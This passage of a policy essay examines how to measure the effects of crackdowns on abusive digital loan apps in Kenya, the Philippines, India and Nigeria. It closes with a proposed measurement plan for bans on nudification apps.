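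Another Kenyan agency counted complaints over the same period and found the opposite. The Competition Authority, which investigates misleading terms and unfair conduct, received 63 complaints about digital lenders in the year to June 2024, up from 16 the year before. Its annual report listed harassment of customers' phone contacts among the growing grievances, according to Mwanaspoti's *Digital lenders named the worst offenders in consumer complaints*. Complaints about digital lenders reached 355 a year later, according to Mwanaspoti's *Complaints about digital lenders jump five times*, which puts the 2024 figure at 67, not 63. Complaints to the authority about everything else fell from 601 to 560, so Kenyans had not simply become more willing to complain.

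The two agencies handle different problems, and the 355 complaints were mainly about charges and misleading terms. Debt shaming may have fallen while lenders found other ways to get more money out of borrowers, but it had not come close to disappearing. Mwanaspoti's *Data Protection Office asks CBK to revoke permits for two digital lenders* reports that Kassait's office later asked the central bank to revoke two lenders' permits, and that Mutiso admitted some licensed lenders had become complacent because they expected lenient enforcement. Borrowers also told Kim and Duvendack (2025) about aggressive debt collection that caused them mental distress.

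### The Philippine figures

The Philippines' National Privacy Commission at least published some of its monthly numbers. It recorded 23 formal complaints about online lenders in January 2019, more than 300 in September and 14 in November. It called this a 90% drop, but a fall from 300 to 14 is more than 95%. Perhaps it was measuring from October, which would mean about 140 complaints that month.

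Some of the people who complained after the commission's publicity in May had probably been waiting for months to do so. Once they had complained, the monthly number of complaints would have fallen even if lenders had changed nothing.

The commission also took several measures close together. In the first week of September it issued its order against the three lenders with the most complaints. The same month it helped fintech associations form an alliance with the central bank and other regulators, and in October it banned 26 more lenders. It linked the fall in complaints to the September order, but that order can't explain all of it. The three lenders had accounted for about 63% of earlier complaints. If every complaint about them had stopped and nothing else had changed, September's 300 complaints would have fallen only to about 111. The rest of the fall must have come from the October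 ban, the end of the backlog or something else.

Formal complaints were only some of those the commission received. In May 2019 it was handling 485 complaints, and borrowers had formally pursued at least 235 of them, according to the National Privacy Commission's *NPC conducts hearings on 48 online lending apps* (2019). A fall in formal cases could therefore mean that fewer people were willing to do the paperwork. The commission could have checked this by publishing monthly totals for emails and social media messages alongside the number of formal cases.

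### How complaints can rise while harm falls

The number of complaints depends on how many people suffer harm and on what share of them complain:

complaints = people harmed × share who complain

A crackdown usually changes both the amount of harm and the share of victims who complain, because victims learn where to complain from the same publicity that frightens operators. If harm falls by 30% while the share who complain doubles, complaints rise by 40%, since 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. It is just as easy to mistake a drop in complaints for a drop in harm, since victims may stop complaining because nothing came of it last time or because another agency has opened a hotline.

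| Invented case | People harassed | Share who complain | Complaints | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | |
| Harassment falls 30%, reporting doubles | 7,000 | 10% | 700 | Up 40% |
| Harassment stays the same, three in four complainants give up | 10,000 | 1.25% | 125 | Down 75% |

In the last row, the regulator could truthfully announce the same 75% fall in complaints that Kenya did.

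In 2025, a Philippine presidential commission against organised crime, known as PAOCC, took up loan app complaints. Reported cases rose from 150 to over 13,000 in two weeks as reporting became easier and more victims learned about it, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Philippines Cracks Down on Abusive Lending Apps After 13,000 Victims Report Harassment*. Technobaboy's *Philippine gov’t targets abusive online lending apps over harassment and privacy violations* (2025) gives the period as two months. Harassment can't plausibly have risen nearly 90-fold in either period, so almost all of the increase must have come from increased reporting.

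A regulator can correct for this with a small survey that asks a random sample of borrowers whether a lender has harassed them and, if so, whether they complained. This shows what share of victims complain. In the second row of the table, that share is 10%, and dividing 700 complaints by 10% gives the true number of victims, 7,000.

### What came after the crackdowns

PAOCC received 47,446 complaints about online lending apps between August 2024 and January 2026, or about 2,600 a month, according to the Inquirer's *PAOCC gets over 47,400 complaints vs online lending apps* (2026). A different agency collected the 14 formal complaints of November 2019 in a different way, so comparing the two figures is not a reliable measure of how much abuse changed. Still, the volume of later complaints makes it clear that the 2019 crackdown had not solved the problem.

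In India, complaints about fraudulent loan apps rose sharply in the state of Telangana in 2025, The Week reported, and new networks often appeared as officials blocked old ones. National figures are harder to interpret because they depend on what officials count. The central bank's ombudsman received 1,325 complaints about digital lending apps between November 2021 and March 2023, about 80 a month, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *#InLokSabha on 24.7.2023* (2023). Another official answer, published by the Parliament of India, gives a figure of 12,903 between April 2021 and November 2022, about 645 a month, because it includes complaints about recovery agents. The wider count is more relevant to borrowers whose relatives receive threatening calls. The government also told parliament in July 2023 that it had no figure for frauds committed through loan apps, so it had no baseline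 for measuring progress.

Governments know how many apps they have blocked. *Centre Blocks 3,718 Fraudulent Apps, Saves ₹11,158 Crore From Cyber Fraud* (Mehta, 2026) reports that I4C, the Indian agency that orders takedowns, had blocked 3,718 fraudulent apps of every kind by 30 June 2026. A total for loan apps alone, like Google's counts of removals, would still measure effort. If an operator splits its business among ten clones, officials may block ten times as many apps while borrowers get the same number of threats. If police jail the operator and nobody replaces it, the count of blocked apps stops growing, just as it would if officials had done nothing. The number of people who installed each app before its removal would be more useful, because it falls when enforcers find apps sooner.

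### What borrowers gain from small digital loans

A crackdown that closes decent lenders along with abusive ones may harm the people it is meant to protect. How much harm it does depends on whether small digital loans help borrowers.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of instant loans, which took place in Nigeria. A lender approved a random half of the new applicants in the trial whatever their credit scores, and put the other half through its usual check. A phone survey about three months later reached 1,618 applicants. Among people the lender would normally have rejected, approval improved a combined score for life satisfaction and depression by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain came from lower depression.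 The loans had no large effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with emergencies, and offering bigger loans made no significant difference.

This is a surprisingly large benefit from first loans that averaged about $15, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The people surveyed were only about 3% of those in the trial, and they had chosen to reply to a text message. They had not yet repaid 46% of the money lent, so some of the relief may have come before they had to repay. The lender also gave people 28 days, charged no late fee and punished default only by refusing further loans, whereas Sudha's lenders started harassing her before her week was up.

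*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) studied a loan in Malawi that cost 10% for 15 days. Most borrowers did not know the terms, and most repaid late and paid substantial late fees. The researchers compared applicants on either side of the approval cutoff and found no evidence that the loans harmed perceived well-being. They also gave some people a short financial literacy lesson by phone, which improved their knowledge and slightly increased demand for the loans but did not make them repay on time. That is discouraging for regulators who hope clearer disclosure will protect borrowers.

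*Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) makes a similar comparison in Kenya. It found that access to M-Shwari, a popular mobile phone loan, made households 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a setback. *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income* (Ngugi, 2025) reports on another study of Kenyan borrowers that found gains in income and employment.

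The loans in the Nigerian, Malawian and M-Shwari studies were expensive but far cheaper than Sudha's, so the findings suggest what people could lose if regulators closed the whole market, not that abusive loan apps help anybody. China came close to closing a whole market with peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match borrowers with individual investors. The government abruptly turned against the industry in 2018, and the last of the sites had closed by 2021. *Consequences of China's 2018 Online Lending Regulation and the Promise of PolicyTech* examined people's credit applications and found that the shutdown held back borrowers' economic development.

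### What lenders did without threats

When Irukera claimed the 80% fall in harassment, he also said that defaults had risen significantly because lenders could no longer use unethical methods. He worried that lenders might leave the market and people who needed short-term loans would be unable to get them, according to Prime Business Africa's *Loan Apps* (2023). He gave no figures for defaults, and record inflation and high interest rates could also have caused the increase.

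Stronger evidence comes from a large Indian lender that lost access to its Android borrowers' call records on 1 January 2019, when Google's rule on call logs took effect. The lender had used the records to identify a borrower's relatives, close friends and colleagues, whom it contacted if the borrower fell behind. It charged about 40% a year on average and its median loan ran for three months, so it was not a typical abusive loan app. *When Privacy Protects but Excludes* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared the lender's Android applicants, about 92% of the total, with its iPhone applicants, whom the rule did not affect.

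After the rule, applications from Android users rose by about 26% relative to those from iPhone users. Their chance of approval fell by about 16 percentage points, against an average of 66%, while defaults hardly changed. The lender could no longer threaten to call borrowers' families, so it became choosier about whom it lent to. The rise in applications nearly offset the lower approval rate, which implies that the number of loans fell by only about 5%, but the mix of borrowers changed. Approval fell most for applicants who were young, poor, from lower castes or new to the lender.

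Some of these people were still worse off four years later. People who applied on Android phones after the rule were 2.2 percentage points less likely to have had a loan from any bank or finance company. Only about one in six of them had lost a loan because of the rule, and for those who had, the effect was about 13.7 points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a first digital loan helps people get ordinary credit later. They treat the rule as a surprise, although Google had announced it the previous October. The early announcement probably matters little, because approvals on the two kinds of phone had moved in parallel until January.

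Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that the rule left borrowers 0.53% better off overall and cut the lender's profits by 15%. Almost all of the borrowers' gain is the value they placed on keeping their call records private, which the researchers infer from the rise in applications. Some of that rise may have come from rejected applicants reapplying, which would make the gain smaller. The model follows a loan only from application to repayment, so it also seems to leave out the credit that people failed to get in later years. It does not count the benefit to relatives and colleagues whom the lender stopped calling, which would make the total gain larger. The measured changes in approvals are better evidence than the 0.53% estimate.

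Nigerian lenders seem to have made the same shift. TechCabal's *Nigeria’s loan apps are pulling back from the small loans* reports that by 2026 many were retreating from loans of 5,000 to 10,000 naira (about $4 to $7) and preferring customers with a verifiable income. Adedeji Olowe, whose company Lendsqr makes loan management software, blamed the loss of phone data and pressure from the consumer commission. Lenders now rely more on credit bureaus, whose comprehensive check costs 1,500 naira, more than the 1,000 naira a lender would earn on a 5,000-naira loan at 20% interest. But a basic check costs only 70 to 100 naira, and other lenders pointed to inflation and a central bank rate of 26.5%, so the crackdown was only one cause.

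If a lender can profit only by frightening a borrower's mother, the borrower may be better off without the loan, so regulators should not count every lost loan as a harm. The harder cases are people who would have repaid without threats but have no credit history to prove it. Irukera wanted a central record of people's creditworthiness, which might help them if it included small loans they repaid on time.

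### Lawful lenders caught in a block

In early February 2023, India's technology ministry ordered internet providers and Google to block a list of lending apps and websites. The list included LazyPay, owned by the Dutch investment firm Prosus, and Indiabulls Home Loans. It also included Kissht, run by a finance company registered with the central bank, according to Outlook Business' *Government To Revoke Ban On Fintech Firms Lazypay, Kissht*. Within days the ministry reversed the orders against these three, as well as Faircent, mPokket and BuddyLoans, according to Inc42's *MeitY Revokes Ban On Some Digital Lending Apps; LazyPay, Kissht Unblocked*.

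An executive at one of the companies told The CapTable (2023) that the company heard about the block from friends at Google and phone companies and never received official notice. Lenders met ministry officials on 8 February, handed over their papers within a day and got clearance on 10 February. The ministry could have asked for the same papers before blocking the apps. It also already had the central bank's list of licensed lenders' apps, which it could have used to check quickly for mistakes.

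The blocked addresses bearing the names of KreditBee, mPokket and True Balance were pages on outside app-download sites, not the lenders' own sites. True Balance said that an impostor was using its name. The ministry may have been right to block some of those pages, but the public could not tell from its list whether the real company was at fault. A block order should name the operator as well as the web address, and a lender registered with the central bank should get a day or two to reply unless borrowers are in immediate danger.

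Nobody seems to have published a count of borrowers who could not borrow or make a payment during the block. The damage was probably modest because the block was short. A small company without a well-known investor or a lawyer in Delhi might have waited much longer for a meeting.

### A measurement plan for nudification apps

A regulator acting against nudification apps could avoid most of these problems by deciding what to measure before it starts. The EU's ban has only just taken effect, so its enforcers still have time to record a baseline. In Nigeria and Kenya, the enforcers announced their own success. To avoid the problems this caused, a university or statistics office should take the measurements and publish them on a fixed schedule, whatever the results.

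The Tech Transparency Project's April search, which tested the first ten results for each term, is a good model for baseline and repeated tests. Once a month, testers in each country would repeat it in both app stores with 30 terms instead of seven. They would also run the terms through a web search engine and Telegram, and follow a sample of social media adverts. Twenty of the terms would stay the same so that the months are comparable. The other ten would change each time and stay secret until the round is over, because stores can block terms they know about. At least three rounds should come before enforcement starts, to show how much the results vary without it.

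The testers would record the share of apps that produced a nude, as the Tech Transparency Project did, and also how many minutes and how much money it took to get the first one. The time and money matter more, because a ban that removes 50 apps does little to stop a schoolboy if anybody can still find another in two minutes. Separate figures for the app stores, the web and Telegram would also reveal displacement, such as when fewer store apps produced nudes but a Telegram bot still made them just as quickly.

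Tests measure how easy the tools are to get, but measuring harm requires a survey. It would ask a random sample of teenagers and adults whether, in the past year, anyone had made a fake nude of them or threatened to. Since many victims never learn that an image exists, it would also ask people, anonymously, whether they had made one. A new ban may make people less willing to admit this, so if the two rates moved in different directions, the victims' reports should count for more.

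**A comparison country.** Without one, a regulator can't separate the effect of its ban from everything else that changed that year. Suppose surveys gave these invented results:

| Teenagers who know of a fake nude of themselves made in the past year | Before the ban | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 4.0% | 3.0% | Down 1.0 point |
| Country without it | 4.0% | 4.4% | Up 0.4 points |

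The best estimate of the ban's effect is the difference between the two changes:

−1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4 percentage points

If the regulator had looked only at its own country, it would have underestimated the effect of its work. If the figure in the other country had also fallen to 3.0%, the ban would probably have achieved nothing. Agarwal and colleagues used the same method to compare Android and iPhone users.

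The surveys have to be large because the rates are low. Detecting an effect of 1.4 points with the usual 80% chance would take about 5,900 teenagers in each country in each round, or nearly 24,000 interviews. The George Mason University survey of American teenagers had 557 respondents. With groups of that size, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points, more than twice the effect. A regulator that can't afford the full survey should say that it can measure access but not harm.

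Switzerland might be a good comparison for the EU, as long as it passes no similar ban, because it shares languages with its neighbours and its teenagers use the same app stores. But if Apple removes an app worldwide because of the EU's rules, Swiss teenagers benefit too, and the comparison understates the ban's effect. It would overstate the effect if operators block EU visitors and advertise more in Switzerland. Monthly tests in Switzerland and the EU would show which was happening. The two app stores can also be compared when one tightens its rules before the other, though a user who can't find an app in one store can still turn to a website.

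**Lawful tools wrongly removed.** Each quarter, independent testers would take a random sample of the apps that stores had removed for nudification and check whether the removals were justified. Stores would have to keep a copy of each removed app and a recording of the test it failed, because its developer may later change the server behind it. Suppose stores removed 500 apps, and testers found that eight of a sample of 100 were lawful tools with reasonable safeguards. The best estimate would be 40 wrongful removals, though the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 75. The published figure should come with the number of developers who got their apps back and how long that took.

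Counting removed apps would miss some of the harm a ban does to ordinary users. A nervous developer may withdraw a photo editor from the country or make it refuse harmless pictures, much as the Indian lender began to reject people who might have repaid. Testers could detect this by sending the most popular image tools the same 200 harmless requests every month, for images such as a swimwear catalogue photo, a medical diagram or a classical nude, and recording how many they refuse. If refusals rose from 4% to 15% after the ban while access to fake nudes stayed the same, the ban would be hurting ordinary users without protecting victims.

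Measurement should continue for at least two years after enforcement begins. The Philippine figures looked excellent two months after the September order, and the harm to rejected Indian borrowers was still visible after four years.
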